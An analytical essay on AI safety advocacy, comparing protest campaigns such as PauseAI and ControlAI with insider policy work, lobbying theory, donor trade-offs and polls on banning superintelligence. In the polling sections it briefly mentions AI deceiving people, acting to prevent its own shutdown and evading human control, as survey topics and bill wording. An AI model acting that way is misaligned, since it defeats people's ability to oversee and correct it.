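ControlAI, a nonprofit based in London, starts with legislators and uses the public to back up its requests. In 2023 it was best known for advertising. Campaign for AI Safety (2023), a smaller group that was putting up billboards before the Bletchley summit, told its supporters that ControlAI was running a bigger campaign in London. From late 2024 ControlAI's staff wrote to British legislators individually, offering to brief them on the risk of extinction. At the end of a briefing they asked the legislator to sign a public statement calling for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. Supporters could also message their own representative through ControlAI's website. By December 2025 more than 100 British parliamentarians had backed the statement.

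Briefings are a standard tool of insider policy work, but ControlAI ends its briefings by asking legislators for a public signature. Each signature gives the next legislator political cover, as the October statement was meant to do, and letters from constituents suggest that signing won't lose them votes. The letters are the weak part, because experienced staff know that writing a message with a website's help takes hardly more effort than adding a signature.

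ControlAI also sees itself as part of a wider movement. Its founder, Andrea Miotti, argued in a TIME essay for a global movement against superintelligence, and PauseAI's *We screened an AI safety documentary in Parliament* recommended the essay to members.

PauseAI UK also tried to work with Parliament. Its screening of Trazzi's film about a failed California AI bill drew two MPs, one member of the House of Lords and four or five staff. In December 2025 the group helped organize a debate on AI safety in Westminster Hall, the Commons' second debating chamber. It sent every MP a memo and drafted parts of some speeches, and Miller believes three MPs used the notes. One of them, Iqbal Mohamed, later proposed an amendment that PauseAI UK had suggested. These numbers are tiny, but a group this small may gain more from one cooperative legislator than from a large audience.

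### A lobbying day in Washington

PauseAI US held its first national lobbying conference, PauseCon, in Washington from April 11 to 14, 2026. The first application deadline was February 20, which gave staff time to look up each volunteer's representatives and request meetings. Felix De Simone, the group's organizing director, arranged meetings for at least 60 people.

The volunteers trained before they went to the Capitol. Local organizers described what had worked at home, such as talking to people queuing at a music festival. A workshop then taught everyone to make the same requests in the same order. Volunteers first ask the member of Congress to support a global treaty halting frontier AI and to speak publicly about the risk of extinction. If that is too much, they ask for support for the AI Risk Evaluation Act, a bill from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a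 Democrat. Volunteers whose representatives sit on certain committees also ask for a hearing.

The trainers spent time on the objection that China would win. They suggested answering that Beijing does not want to lose control of AI either, that Cold War enemies negotiated, and that governments could verify a halt through the chip supply chain. Connor Leahy, a guest speaker who campaigns against superintelligence, advised people to say "multilateral agreement" instead of "treaty", since the Senate has to ratify a treaty. One participant thought that was good advice for a think-tank expert, but noted that "treaty" is short enough to fit on a sign.

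In the meeting, the constituent speaks first, because the office answers to its own voters, and a companion can add technical or policy knowledge. Volunteers nearly always meet staff rather than the member of Congress. One group had an appointment with Representative Veronica Escobar of Texas, but she had to vote and only came by to say hello. When an office had no free slot, volunteers walked in anyway, left their material and asked whom to contact later.

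The trainers told volunteers to keep writing to the staff member they had met after the meeting. One organizer had pestered his representative's office for weeks until it became supportive. It is hard to know how often this works. One participant came away proud and hopeful but admitted that staff are paid to make every visitor feel heard. That participant's representatives were all Democrats, who could do little to schedule hearings while Republicans controlled the committees. The volunteers also rallied outside the Capitol, where few passersby paid attention, though the participant thought the rally had brought the group closer. PauseAI US hoped to grow from about 30 local groups to about 75 during the year.

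### Putting pressure on the companies

PauseAI requires its protesters to obey the law. Members of Stop AI, a San Francisco group, have blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices, and police have arrested several of them. The group wants the US government to shut down OpenAI, close every other company building AGI and ban AGI permanently.

In September 2025 activists turned to hunger strikes. Guido Reichstadter of Stop AI fasted for about a month outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco. Outside Google DeepMind in London, Trazzi fasted for a week and Denys Sheremet for a little more than two. The London strikers wanted Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, to say publicly that the company would stop building more advanced models if its rivals did the same. The demand is clever because an executive who agrees gives up nothing until everybody else agrees, and can no longer blame competitors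 for the race.

In February 2026, marchers in London made a similar request to all the leading companies. According to PauseAI (2026), Hassabis had by then said he would support a pause in principle, and the marchers wanted the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic to do the same. His reported words, "I think so", fell well short of a commitment.

PauseAI UK has also campaigned for less than a pause. In June 2025 about 60 people protested outside DeepMind because it had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without honoring earlier safety commitments. In August the branch published an open letter about this, signed by 63 UK politicians. TIME reported that DeepMind had not given Britain's AI Security Institute access to the model before release. A few months later the institute got early access to Gemini 3 Pro. The embarrassment may have helped, though DeepMind might have granted access anyway. The letter only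 asked DeepMind to keep an existing promise, so even if it worked, that would be little evidence that the company would give up its next model.

PauseAI US expects less from AI companies and doesn't work with them at all, because it believes people who do end up serving the industry. Its leaders favor "moralizing, confrontational advocacy" aimed at the public and Congress. Both branches think only governments can make a pause hold, but they disagree over whether a chief executive's endorsement would help persuade them.

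QuitGPT, a consumer boycott that spread in early 2026, had little to do with superintelligence. Its organizers urged people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions because OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had given millions of dollars to a pro-Trump political fund, and because the US immigration enforcement agency was screening job applicants with a tool built on an OpenAI model. The boycott grew much larger after the end of February, when the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, which had refused to allow the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement within hours. Customers had shown that they would punish an AI company, but many of them moved to Claude and so gave their money to another company in the same race.

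### The marches of 2026

PauseAI's year of larger events began in Brussels, where volunteers from several countries trained from February 21. On February 23 they attended a conference inside the European Parliament. Stuart Russell spoke there, as did Brando Benifei, an Italian member who had helped write the EU's AI Act. The volunteers then demonstrated on the square outside.

On February 28, marchers walked from OpenAI's London office through King's Cross to Google's and Meta's. PauseAI counted more than 300 people and called it the largest protest ever specifically about AI. Its partner Pull the Plug, a new group that opposes the harms of existing AI products, estimated 500. A volunteer wrote of "thousands" in Extinction Rebellion UK's *MARCH AGAINST THE MACHINES* (2026), but no other count supports that. In March, nearly 200 people marched in San Francisco to demand that the companies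 stop racing.

The Bay Area turnouts that followed the September warnings were much smaller. Torrez's *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (2026) reports that about two dozen people rallied on September 17 outside Dreamforce, a large software conference. On October 20 activists in 50 US cities and campuses joined a walkout to "freeze" AI, but KQED's *'Freeze AI Now'* (2026) again reports only about two dozen outside OpenAI. Both events were on working days, which must have kept some people away. The walkout's organizer, Irreplaceable, had existed only since August. Its *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists partners with far more members than PauseAI, including National Nurses United and the Women's March, so the low turnout outside OpenAI suggests that listing an organization as a partner doesn't bring out many of its members.

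Protests in London did better. On November 21, about 1,000 people, most of them young, marched from the BBC to Downing Street with PauseAI UK, according to CiudadCCS's *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA*. Anadolu Agency's *Rreziku i zhdukjes njerëzore* put the crowd only in the hundreds. On December 5, Extinction Rebellion and Pull the Plug led hundreds more along much the same route behind giant heads of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, describes a protest that was as much about the energy use of data centers as about who controls AI.

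### Does attendance double every seven months?

PauseAI UK estimates that attendance at its protests has doubled about every seven months. Miller calls the estimate very rough and says nobody should rely on the exact number, but the branch's vision of a mass movement depends on protests continuing to grow at this rate.

Going from 300 marchers to one million is an increase of about 3,333 times, or 11.7 doublings. At seven months per doubling, that would take 82 months, or nearly seven years, reaching one million around the end of 2032.

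The November march offers a first check on the seven-month doubling estimate. It came almost nine months after the February march, so starting from 300 people, the estimate predicts a crowd of about 710. A crowd of 1,000 would imply a doubling time of about five months. If "hundreds" is closer to the truth, and the real figure was 700, the seven-month estimate is almost exactly right. The result also depends on whom one counts in February, because PauseAI shared that march with other groups.

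| Marchers counted in February 2026 | Doubling time, if 1,000 came in November | Date of the first million |
|---|---|---|
| 150 (a low estimate of those who came for PauseAI) | 3.2 months | mid-2029 |
| 300 (PauseAI's count) | 5 months | early 2031 |
| 500 (Pull the Plug's count) | 8.7 months | early 2034 |

Two marches are too few to show which row is right. Miller says a February 2025 protest was disappointing because he was busy and put less work into it, and that turnout always follows the work that goes into organizing. If so, growth may stop when the staff run out of time or money, however alarming AI becomes, which is a decent argument for funding them.

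Many activists think there is much less time than the table allows. Miller told Foot that a 10% chance of extinction without a pause was "somewhat optimistic". A marcher named Chris told Anadolu Agency that experts were warning of superintelligence within one or two years. Trazzi used a forecast that AI would outdo the best human experts at almost everything by February 2029. A crowd of 1,000 in November 2026 would grow to about 14,500 by that date if it doubled every seven months, or about 42,000 if it doubled every five. Either would be a very large protest about AI, but neither is close to a million.

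So the mass-movement plan needs the disaster, or something like it, to multiply the number of participants at once. The September surge was a mild test. Tens of thousands of people joined PauseAI UK's list, and two months later about 1,000 people marched. Even if only 20,000 had joined, at most one in 20 of them marched, and probably fewer, since some of the marchers must have been members already. PauseAI, too, finds it hard to turn sign-ups into participants, although that is its purpose.

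The sugar-lobby plan fits the timeline better. About 100 people reliably took part in early 2026. If that number doubled every seven months, it would reach 10,000 around the start of 2030. That is still late if Trazzi's forecast is right, but a few thousand organized constituents could matter to some legislators well before then.

### Doubts among the marchers

Protests do not always reflect the concerns of the people who join them. One man who marched in February believes that superintelligence would kill everyone, but otherwise welcomes AI progress. He liked walking with people who wanted to survive, and he respected PauseAI's organizers. But he thought most of the speeches were generic attacks on big technology companies, and he stayed silent during chants such as "Stop the slop". In the small-group discussions after the march, three people at his table worried mainly about extinction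 and three about other things, but the summary included extinction as only one item on a long list. Another table could agree only that people should be able to hide the AI buttons in apps like WhatsApp. He said he might join another PauseAI protest, but probably not one with partners he disliked.

PauseAI's leaders accept that drawback. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* reports that Maxime Fournes, the head of PauseAI Global, told the marchers that they disagreed about many things but all thought AI should slow down. A full-time volunteer argued that the alliance had brought in more people without weakening the message much, and that someone who fears losing power to machines can come to fear extinction. But the march set off a long argument inside PauseAI UK about whether chanting "techbros" put people off.

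Online quarrels had led the participant who came away hopeful to expect to disagree with PauseAI US, but in Washington he found its requests close to his own. The group talked about confrontation, but its training taught volunteers to be polite.

The sharpest disagreement there was over technical AI safety research. PauseAI US supports it only cautiously, because some of it makes models more capable and much of it depends on access that the companies control. One critic called that position insane. He argued that a few conscientious researchers cannot bring about a pause by quitting the field, and that their alignment work may be the only protection left if no treaty comes.

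## The case for continuing to work inside government

The simplest reason to keep doing insider policy work after the White House lost interest in safety is that, even if campaigners win, officials will need help from people who understand AI to turn the campaigners' demand into rules. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie defends this work from experience in *The invisible side of AI governance*. He co-founded CeSIA, the French Center for AI Safety, which does about 70% of its work through private memos and letters to individual policymakers. He guesses that maybe 90% of the policy work in administrations is largely invisible, so anyone judging from the news would underrate it. Nobody can check that figure, and as an insider he has an interest in a high estimate, but political scientists have reached a similar view of quiet help in a different way.

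### Lobbying as a subsidy

Lobbyists spend most of their time on legislators who already agree with them. Many theories have trouble explaining this because they treat lobbying as persuasion or as a trade of campaign money for votes. *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) instead treats it as a gift of labor and knowledge. Legislators care about many issues but have little time and few staff, and they have to work at an issue to influence it. A lobbyist specializes in one issue and can supply analysis, draft amendments, write speeches and report which colleagues are wavering. This help lets legislators do more to pursue the goals they already have.

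In the model, an office divides its limited effort between the lobbyist's issue and everything else. A simple gift lets it do more of both, in the same proportions as before. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an office spends a tenth of its time on AI. If a lobbyist saves it ten hours by writing a speech, one of those hours goes to AI and nine go elsewhere. An office that spends half its time on AI would spend five of the ten hours on it, so lobbyists gain most by helping their strongest allies. In practice, most help works more like a matching grant, drawing the office's own time toward the issue, because a good amendment is useless until an aide drops other work to refine it and find votes.

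Hall and Deardorff conclude that lobbyists will rarely lobby undecided legislators and will ignore opponents, since lobbyists cannot "de-subsidize" an office. They will also favor effective allies, such as committee leaders and members of the majority party. Groups without money or voters can still get access if their expertise is useful, and AI safety groups were in roughly this position in 2023.

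### When the administration disagrees

On this theory, insiders had no reason to keep sending safety proposals to David Sacks and should have turned to allies elsewhere, including members of Congress who could question what the agencies were doing. Hall and Miler (2008), in *What Happens After the Alarm?*, tested this use of the subsidy on a fight over air pollution. The Environmental Protection Agency proposed stricter limits on smog and soot in late 1996, and health groups and polluting industries lobbied on opposite sides. Using interviews with the lobbyists and the groups' records, Hall and Miler found that each side helped sympathetic legislators, and that this help led the legislators to intervene more with the agency. Business groups had the advantage, though not because of their campaign contributions. President Clinton approved the revised standards in June 1997. The study covers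 a single case, and it measured how hard legislators worked, so it doesn't show that they changed the rule.

AI groups had few allies to subsidize. In a companion post, *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, Segerie reports that 40 current members of Congress, about 7%, have publicly discussed AGI or loss of control. He names Josh Hawley, Richard Blumenthal and Bernie Sanders as having gone furthest. By Hall and Deardorff's reasoning, Hawley is the most valuable of the three because he belongs to the majority party.

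Under a hostile administration, a group also has to give its legislative allies more help to get the same progress. Hall and Deardorff suggest that when a proposal's chances fall, a single-issue group may lobby harder while legislators, who have other interests, turn to something more promising. Legislators in the smog case also had a proposed rule to attack or defend, whereas the complaint in 2025 was mostly that agencies had stopped doing things, which gives a friendly senator less to amend.

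### Detail and readiness

Insiders' strongest claim is that good AI rules need technical detail that public campaigns cannot supply. The position paper *Technical Research and Talent is Needed for Effective AI Governance* (2024) warns that badly designed registration, disclosure or approval requirements could fail to make AI products safe, burden research and favor the largest companies. The details also go out of date. Anton Leicht, a fellow at Carnegie, argued in September 2025 that a movement built around a pause at GPT-4's level, or a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, would already have had an unworkable demand. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, he adds that members often see a change of demand as betrayal. Road-safety campaigners could move from seat belts to speed limits because they had a visible measure of harm in road deaths, which campaigners against extinction risk lack.

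This objection applies better to thresholds than to the October 2025 sentence, though a government that accepted the sentence would still need someone to supply the numbers. In Segerie's own, modest example of detailed work, CeSIA helped add questions on whistleblower protection and thresholds for severe risk to the list that companies answer publicly under the Hiroshima AI Process, a G7 reporting scheme.

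Advisers also need to be in place before a crisis. Segerie describes starting out in "bazooka" mode, bringing urgent talking points to each meeting as if there would never be another. He thinks this can work in a parliament with hundreds of members, but in an executive branch where three or four connected people matter, one bad meeting can end an adviser's access to all of them. He now tries to be a useful assistant who sends short notes on whatever the official is working on that month. Eventually the assistant becomes a trusted adviser, and the official calls with a question about AI risk.

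Advocates who start making their case to officials on the day of a disaster would be too late. When Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed governments about cyberattacks in 2026, Segerie tried to use the moment but admits that CeSIA was too slow. Officials took the cyber risk more seriously but did not start worrying about loss of control. PauseAI UK's plan for a mass movement depends on a disaster, which might likewise lead to rules about the wrong risk unless officials had already heard the argument about loss of control.

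In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, recommends writing blueprints for regulation that is impossible today. Whittlestone thinks political interest could return, perhaps after an AI-related incident. Indeed, by mid-2026 the Trump administration had issued a new executive order on AI, though Segerie called its provisions fragile.

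In the meantime, Whittlestone suggests policies that reduce AI risk and also serve the government's existing goals. Using AI to develop vaccines appeals to officials who care about innovation and might help against engineered pathogens. Testing what models can do interests national security officials, and any government has reason to prepare for a large cyberattack. She insists that the overlap be genuine. Leicht agrees on practical grounds in *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*, where he doubts that renaming safety as "security" fools anyone when the demands are unchanged.

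### Staying out of party politics

Quiet work may also keep an issue from becoming partisan. In *tlevin's Shortform*, a 2024 post, Trevor Levin observed that Washington's more effective groups tend to look for small wins that are good in themselves, are hard to reverse, and make the next request look smaller. Radical proposals can instead make their supporters and allies look unreasonable. Levin said he knew of little systematic evidence either way.

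Leicht worries that a movement would not stay focused on safety. To grow, it would have to draw on anger about jobs, data centers and large technology companies. These issues are easier to campaign on than loss of control, so they would gradually displace it. He compares this with the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union, which united people with very different motives around one demand but could not unite them around another. The small-group discussions after PauseAI's February march were a mild example, since extinction was one of many topics.

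Leicht also thinks organized support is worth less to politicians than spontaneous support. He believes 99 senators voted against the ban on state AI laws because they thought the opposition to it was genuine. If safety donors had built that opposition, the ban's supporters could have dismissed it. Sacks tried to do this two months later when he spoke of a "Doomer Industrial Complex".

But Leicht is an awkward ally for insiders. Earlier in 2025 he had called their 2023 methods obsolete, because politicians no longer thought they needed AI explained to them and the experts had acquired political reputations. Quiet bipartisan deals still happen in what Washington calls Secret Congress, but only on policies that demand so little that neither party gains by fighting over them, and slowing frontier AI would demand a lot. Instead of a broad movement, he prefers narrow groups with their own constituencies,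 such as Encode, which combines youth advocacy with legislation on child sexual abuse material.

### What campaigners reply

Campaigners answer that insiders gain access by leaving out the most important point. Much of the evidence for this comes from Segerie, who is on the insiders' side. He says almost all the think tanks whose staff discuss extinction with him in private obscure it in public, and CeSIA itself once removed the page about risks from its website. About ten organizations, most of which had signed a public call for limits on AI, drafted a joint submission to an international consultation without naming any specific risk. They feared that an official who disagreed about one risk would stop reading. CeSIA declined to sign and sent its own submission.

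One of Segerie's main measures of success is how often official documents cite CeSIA's recommendations. Gabriel Alfour, who devised ControlAI's program of briefing legislators, objects that officials cite language they already found acceptable, so a high count may show that the adviser has moved toward the government's position. Another critic, who works in French AI policy and commented on the post, adds that outsiders cannot correct bad advice given in private, and that a clumsy group can ruin every group's access to officials without anyone finding out.

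In *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community* (2026), Alfour argues that most policymakers have never heard of superintelligence or the risk of extinction. Somebody could simply tell them, but think tanks worry about respectability, as if officials had already heard the case and needed careful persuading. Insiders can accept this argument and keep doing their work, since they can tell officials in briefings. But it weakens the reason for leaving extinction out of those briefings.

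The subsidy theory itself leads to the more damaging reply, because free expertise is worthless to an official who doesn't want to use it. Segerie concedes that if the United States refuses to engage through 2028, much of CeSIA's strategy will have to wait. Insiders have mostly treated the lack of political will as a fact to work around. Holly Elmore, who started PauseAI US, recalls in *Overton window shift amnesia* that AI safety experts in Berkeley once told her a pause was nearly impossible. They granted that it polled well but said voters did not care much. Three years later, she writes, the idea is rapidly becoming acceptable and the experts have forgotten what they said. In 2026, ChinaTalk's *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis* introduced an interview with Leicht by remarking on how much more salient AI had become in six months.

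### A division of labor

Many people on both sides accept that working inside government and campaigning publicly do different jobs. In Hall and Deardorff's theory, grassroots pressure changes what legislators want, while a lobbying subsidy changes only what they can do. When constituents start to care about an issue, a legislator who already agrees with them works harder on it, and an undecided one may decide to support it. A firm opponent may vote the same way but fight less, to avoid blame. Campaigns can therefore help even when they convert no opponents.

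Wolton's *Lobbying, inside and out* (2021) models a politician who chooses how far a reform should go while one group pushes for change and another defends the status quo. Groups use inside lobbying to shape the proposal's content and outside lobbying to affect its fate. Heavy inside spending goes with compromise, which Wolton reads as a sign of the status quo group's influence. That should worry safety advocates, because industry has far more access. Segerie cites a count by the watchdog group Corporate Europe Observatory, which found that of 97 senior-level European Commission meetings on AI in 2023, 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society groups and one with academics.

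Segerie once wrote in a draft that the general public has no power, but he has since retracted the claim, having noticed that child safety tops the AI agenda in several countries mostly because voters care about it. CeSIA also cites a poll showing nine-to-one French support for limits on AI when it tells advisers that they can back a measure without political risk. Public opinion makes these private conversations easier, though a poll causes an insider much less trouble than a march does.

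### Comparing the two at the margin

A donor needs to know what the next dollar would do, not which approach matters more overall. Let *p* be the chance that Washington becomes willing to pass serious rules within the next few years, and *q* the value of the resulting policy, where 100 is the best anyone could hope for. The expected value is *p* × *q*. Roughly, campaigners raise *p* and insiders raise *q*. A small increase in *q* adds *p* times its size to the expected value, and a small increase in *p* adds *q* times its size. Insiders are therefore worth more when Washington is likely to become willing to act, and campaigners are worth more when a good plan is ready.

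How much a given sum changes *p* or *q* depends on how crowded the field is. Segerie cites figures of about 200 full-time researchers and 56 advocates in US AI governance, which suggest that advocacy is less crowded. But the count of advocates combines lobbyists and public campaigners, so it doesn't show which of the two needs money. Leicht, in *The Flood*, warns that only a handful of advocacy groups in Washington can absorb the donations now coming. Still, a second group with the same message may be useful, because officials tend to believe a warning they have heard from several independent people.

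The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that *p*, the chance of an opening, is 20% and *q*, the policy's value, is 30, for an expected value of 6. A donor can give $10 million to insiders, who would raise the policy's value from 30 to 36, or to campaigners, who would raise the chance of an opening from 20% to 23%. Funding insiders would add 1.2 to the expected value (0.20 × 6), while funding campaigners would add 0.9 (0.03 × 30). The table changes one assumption at a time.

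| Assumption | Gain from insiders | Gain from campaigners |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| The chance of an opening starts at 10% | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Insider work is crowded, so the money adds 3 points instead of 6 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Insiders already have a plan worth 50 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| The campaign alienates officials, and the policy's value falls from 30 to 28 | 1.2 | 0.4 |

The simplest way to reverse the answer is to change the starting chance of an opening. Campaigners are the better use of money if that chance is below 15%, and insiders are if it is above. With the original numbers, funding both adds about 2.3, slightly more than the sum of their separate gains (2.1), because each makes the other more useful.

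Much of the disagreement about strategy is over that starting chance, which depends partly on how long one is willing to wait. A five-year period would include a new president, which strengthens the case for working inside government. For someone who expects superintelligence in two years, only the present administration counts, which strengthens the case for campaigning, provided that campaigners can build pressure that fast. Segerie thinks public pressure works more slowly than access to an executive but lasts longer, since an election can end an adviser's influence. The example also assumes that any opening leads to something good. Leicht points out that many laws would satisfy voters who want AI regulated without making anyone safer. If a campaign mostly produced laws like that, raising *p* would be worth very little.

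## What polls show about public support

The Future of Life Institute believes that most Americans oppose building superintelligence. Its main evidence is a poll of 2,000 adults that it published three days before its October 2025 statement. However, the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that in June 2026 likely voters chose mandatory safety standards over a ban on more powerful AI by three to one. Many people could have given both answers, because the pollsters offered them different choices.

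### What FLI's respondents read and answered

The public affairs firm Bryson Gillette ran FLI's poll online from September 29 to October 5, 2025. Few people have a settled opinion about superintelligence, so the firm explained it first. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) defines "superhuman AI" as systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks". The examples included inventing new technologies, outmaneuvering human organizations and designing better AI. Respondents also read that Meta and OpenAI intended to build such systems, and that many researchers thought superhuman AI could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks. The description ended with supporters' promises of enormous benefits and critics' warnings of extreme risks.

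This definition is close to the one on the statement's own site, and the last sentence is balanced. The passage about speed is less neutral, because a sudden jump in ability is one of the main reasons people fear losing control. The firm showed its whole sample the same description, so nobody can tell how much that passage affected the answers.

Among respondents, 67% said that solving major scientific challenges was a good reason to develop superhuman AI, and 66% said that possible human extinction was a good reason not to, so at least 33% accepted both reasons. On the overall question, 64% were "not bought in". This group combines the 30% of all adults who thought nobody should ever develop superhuman AI and the roughly 34% who would allow it once someone had confirmed that it was safe and controllable. Another 16% were "bought in", and the firm classed 16% as ambiguous.

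Respondents also rated several approaches to AI development one at a time. In the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), 73% supported "slow, heavily regulated" development, and 64% supported an immediate pause until developers prove the technology safe. Only 5% wanted companies to develop advanced AI as quickly as possible, a position FLI equates with supporting the status quo.

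The Future of Life Institute says that people who know more about AI want tighter safeguards. Bryson Gillette tested respondents on what AI can already do, and 72% of high scorers were unconvinced about superhuman AI, compared with 49% of low scorers. But the test covered whether AI can already deceive people and act to prevent its own shutdown. People who follow AI safety news know those answers, so a high score partly measures exposure to the safety argument. Respondents who worked in AI or machine learning were more open to fast development, and 52% supported unrestricted development.

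### Agreeing with everything

When people rate proposals one at a time, many approve of proposals that conflict. About as many of FLI's respondents supported regulating AI like pharmaceuticals, with extensive testing before release, as supported heavy regulation, and those two positions are compatible. But Bryson Gillette also asked about regulating AI like software, most of which companies can release without anyone's approval. That option came third in total support, ahead of the immediate pause, so at least 64% supported it. If about 73% supported regulating AI like drugs, more than a third of the sample must have supported both. The AI workers also supported conflicting proposals. More than half supported unrestricted development, but heavily regulated development had the most support among them.

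Acquiescence, people's tendency to agree with whatever a pollster proposes, could inflate the 73% support for heavy regulation and the 64% support for an immediate pause. It is a poor explanation for the 64% who did not support superhuman AI, because that question made people choose between positions.

### Do 95% of Americans oppose a race?

The full set of answers about superhuman AI doesn't support concluding from the 5% figure that the other 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. The approximate figures below come from subtracting one published figure from another.

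| Position on superhuman AI | Share of adults |
|---|---|
| Nobody should ever develop it | 30% |
| Develop it only after confirming that it is safe and controllable | about 34% |
| Ambiguous | 16% |
| Develop it through normal business processes | about 11% |
| Develop it as quickly as possible | 5% |
| Everyone else | about 4% |

The 95% would include people with no clear position and the 11% who were content with normal business processes, which produced the present race. FLI can fairly claim that very few Americans want speed for its own sake and that nearly two-thirds would not build superhuman AI now. The inflated number makes it easier for critics to dismiss that large majority.

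### The case that voters want standards and not a ban

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that polls on AI, surveyed 1,007 likely voters on June 10 and 11, 2026. It concluded instead that the public wants mandatory standards and supports a ban mainly when the only alternative is no rules.

The AI Policy Institute's main questions made respondents choose between two approaches at a time, and its *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the exact wording. Under "no regulation", users would bear all responsibility for illegal activity and developers would face no new requirements. Under "regulatory guardrails", developers of the most advanced models would have to adopt safety measures and security standards, including guardrails against bioweapons and against AI "evading human control". Under the "ban", building anything more powerful than existing systems would be illegal until research proved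 such systems safe.

Respondents preferred guardrails to no regulation by 78% to 8%, and to the ban by 66% to 21%. They preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%. Neither Democrats nor Republicans as a whole preferred the ban to guardrails, though 26% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans did.

AIPI found the same pattern with local data centers. Respondents preferred a ban on building them to a data center with no AI rules, by 57% to 21%. But they preferred a data center whose AI systems had to meet safety requirements to a ban, by 47% to 38%.

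Other survey results are consistent with this. In an earlier survey reported in the AI Policy Institute's *Voters Prefer AI Regulation that Mandates Safety Measures Over Industry Self-Regulation*, 80% of voters chose mandatory standards from four approaches. FLI's respondents supported heavy regulation somewhat more than an immediate pause. Whittaker's *Proceed with Caution* (2026) reported that voters in a July survey for Third Way, a center-left think tank, worried most about immediate risks to their families and wanted guardrails against them.

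Campaigners for prohibition have two good answers. First, AIPI made the guardrails sound very attractive. Its report describes forced choices that pair each option with its strongest objection, but this question included no objection to guardrails, such as their cost or the chance that they would fail. Respondents chose between a ban and a promise that AI would not evade human control. If that promise could be kept, few people would need a ban, but groups like the Machine Intelligence Research Institute want a halt because they think nobody knows how to keep it for superintelligence. Second, a regulator who enforced the guardrails literally might have to refuse permission for superintelligence anyway.

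AIPI also tested a broader ban than the one FLI proposes. FLI's statement would let companies build better models short of superintelligence, whereas AIPI's ban would stop the next generation of models. AIPI's ban is much closer to what PauseAI wants, so the 66% to 21% result is worse for PauseAI than for FLI.

### Where the gap comes from

In AIPI's survey, 82% of respondents agreed that AI companies should hold off building systems smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over them, and 8% disagreed. But only 21% chose the ban over guardrails.

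The Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles* (2026) reports a February poll in which about 1,000 likely voters rated a statement almost identical to the October sentence, including the word "prohibited". Of these voters, 45% strongly agreed, 24% partly agreed, 24% were not sure and 9% disagreed. In September the progressive firm Data for Progress tested support for the Sanders–Casar bill, which would ban superintelligence permanently and pause other advanced AI until a new regulator had set rules. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported that 68% of more than 1,300 likely voters supported the bill and 25% opposed it.

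| Question | Pollster and date | Share for stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Don't build smarter-than-human AI until companies can control it (agree or disagree) | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 82% |
| Prohibit superintelligence until there is scientific consensus and public support (agree or disagree) | Future of Life Institute, February 2026 | 69% |
| Ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI (support or oppose) | Data for Progress, September 2026 | 68% |
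| Develop superhuman AI never, or only once it is safe (one position from a list) | Bryson Gillette, autumn 2025 | 64% |
| Ban anything more powerful than today's AI, or have no regulation | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 63% |
| Ban anything more powerful than today's AI, or require guardrails | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 21% |

The choice of alternative accounts for 42 points of the 61-point gap. AIPI worded the ban almost identically in its last two questions, but support fell from 63% to 21% when the alternative was guardrails instead of no regulation. If the same people answered both questions, at least 42% of the sample would accept a ban over no regulation but would not choose it over guardrails.

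The remaining 19 points are the gap between the 82% who agreed with the statement and the 63% who chose a ban over no rules. FLI's February question helps break down this gap. Like AIPI's statement, it asked for agreement and mentioned no costs, but it proposed a legal prohibition and required scientific consensus. Agreement was 13 points lower than with AIPI's statement, the share answering "not sure" was higher by nearly as much, and disagreement was almost the same. Many people who think companies should prove control first seem to become unsure, rather than opposed, when the proposal is a prohibition.

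The remaining 6 points combine the effect of a forced choice with the effect of a broader ban. FLI's two polls give a rough measure of the effect of question format alone. On superintelligence, 69% agreed with a statement and 64% picked a similar position from a list, so people's tendency to agree with statements may add about five points. These smaller estimates compare different samples, with margins of error between 2 and 5 points. Only the 42 points come from a comparison within a single survey.

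So question format explains little of the gap, most of which comes from asking people what they prefer instead of what they would accept. While Washington offers voters almost no regulation of AI, the 63% is a better guide to how they would react to a proposed ban. Once a senator proposes serious standards, the 21% becomes more relevant. An opponent of a ban can therefore easily counter the 63% figure, but only by supporting regulation.

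In the Data for Progress poll, 68% supported a permanent ban, while only 30% of FLI's respondents had said "never" a year earlier. Opinion may have changed, but the questions also differed. The bill described superintelligence as AI that could surpass human cognition and resist attempts to shut it down, which few people would want under any conditions. Voters also had to accept or reject the ban together with the temporary pause, so some may have accepted the ban to get the pause.

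### Experiments with wording

Pollsters can measure the effect of wording more cleanly by showing randomly chosen halves of a sample different versions of one question. In early 2025, Rethink Priorities, a research group that advises philanthropic funders, showed about half of 2,818 respondents a statement of concern about ethical problems such as biased algorithms and lost privacy. The others read a version that ranked those problems above more speculative dangers. On a scale from −3 to +3, average agreement was 1.4 for the plain statement and 1.0 for the comparison. The public seems to care about both kinds of harm, and some people are reluctant to agree with a statement that dismisses one of them.

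The same survey is relevant to the argument that voters worry about jobs and cheating while campaigners worry about extinction. A statement that AI poses significant danger scored 1.2, and people who agreed with it also tended to agree that ethics should come before speculation. A habit of agreeing with every statement can't by itself explain these results, because a statement in favor of accelerating AI scored −0.3, and people who agreed with the warnings were less likely to agree with it.

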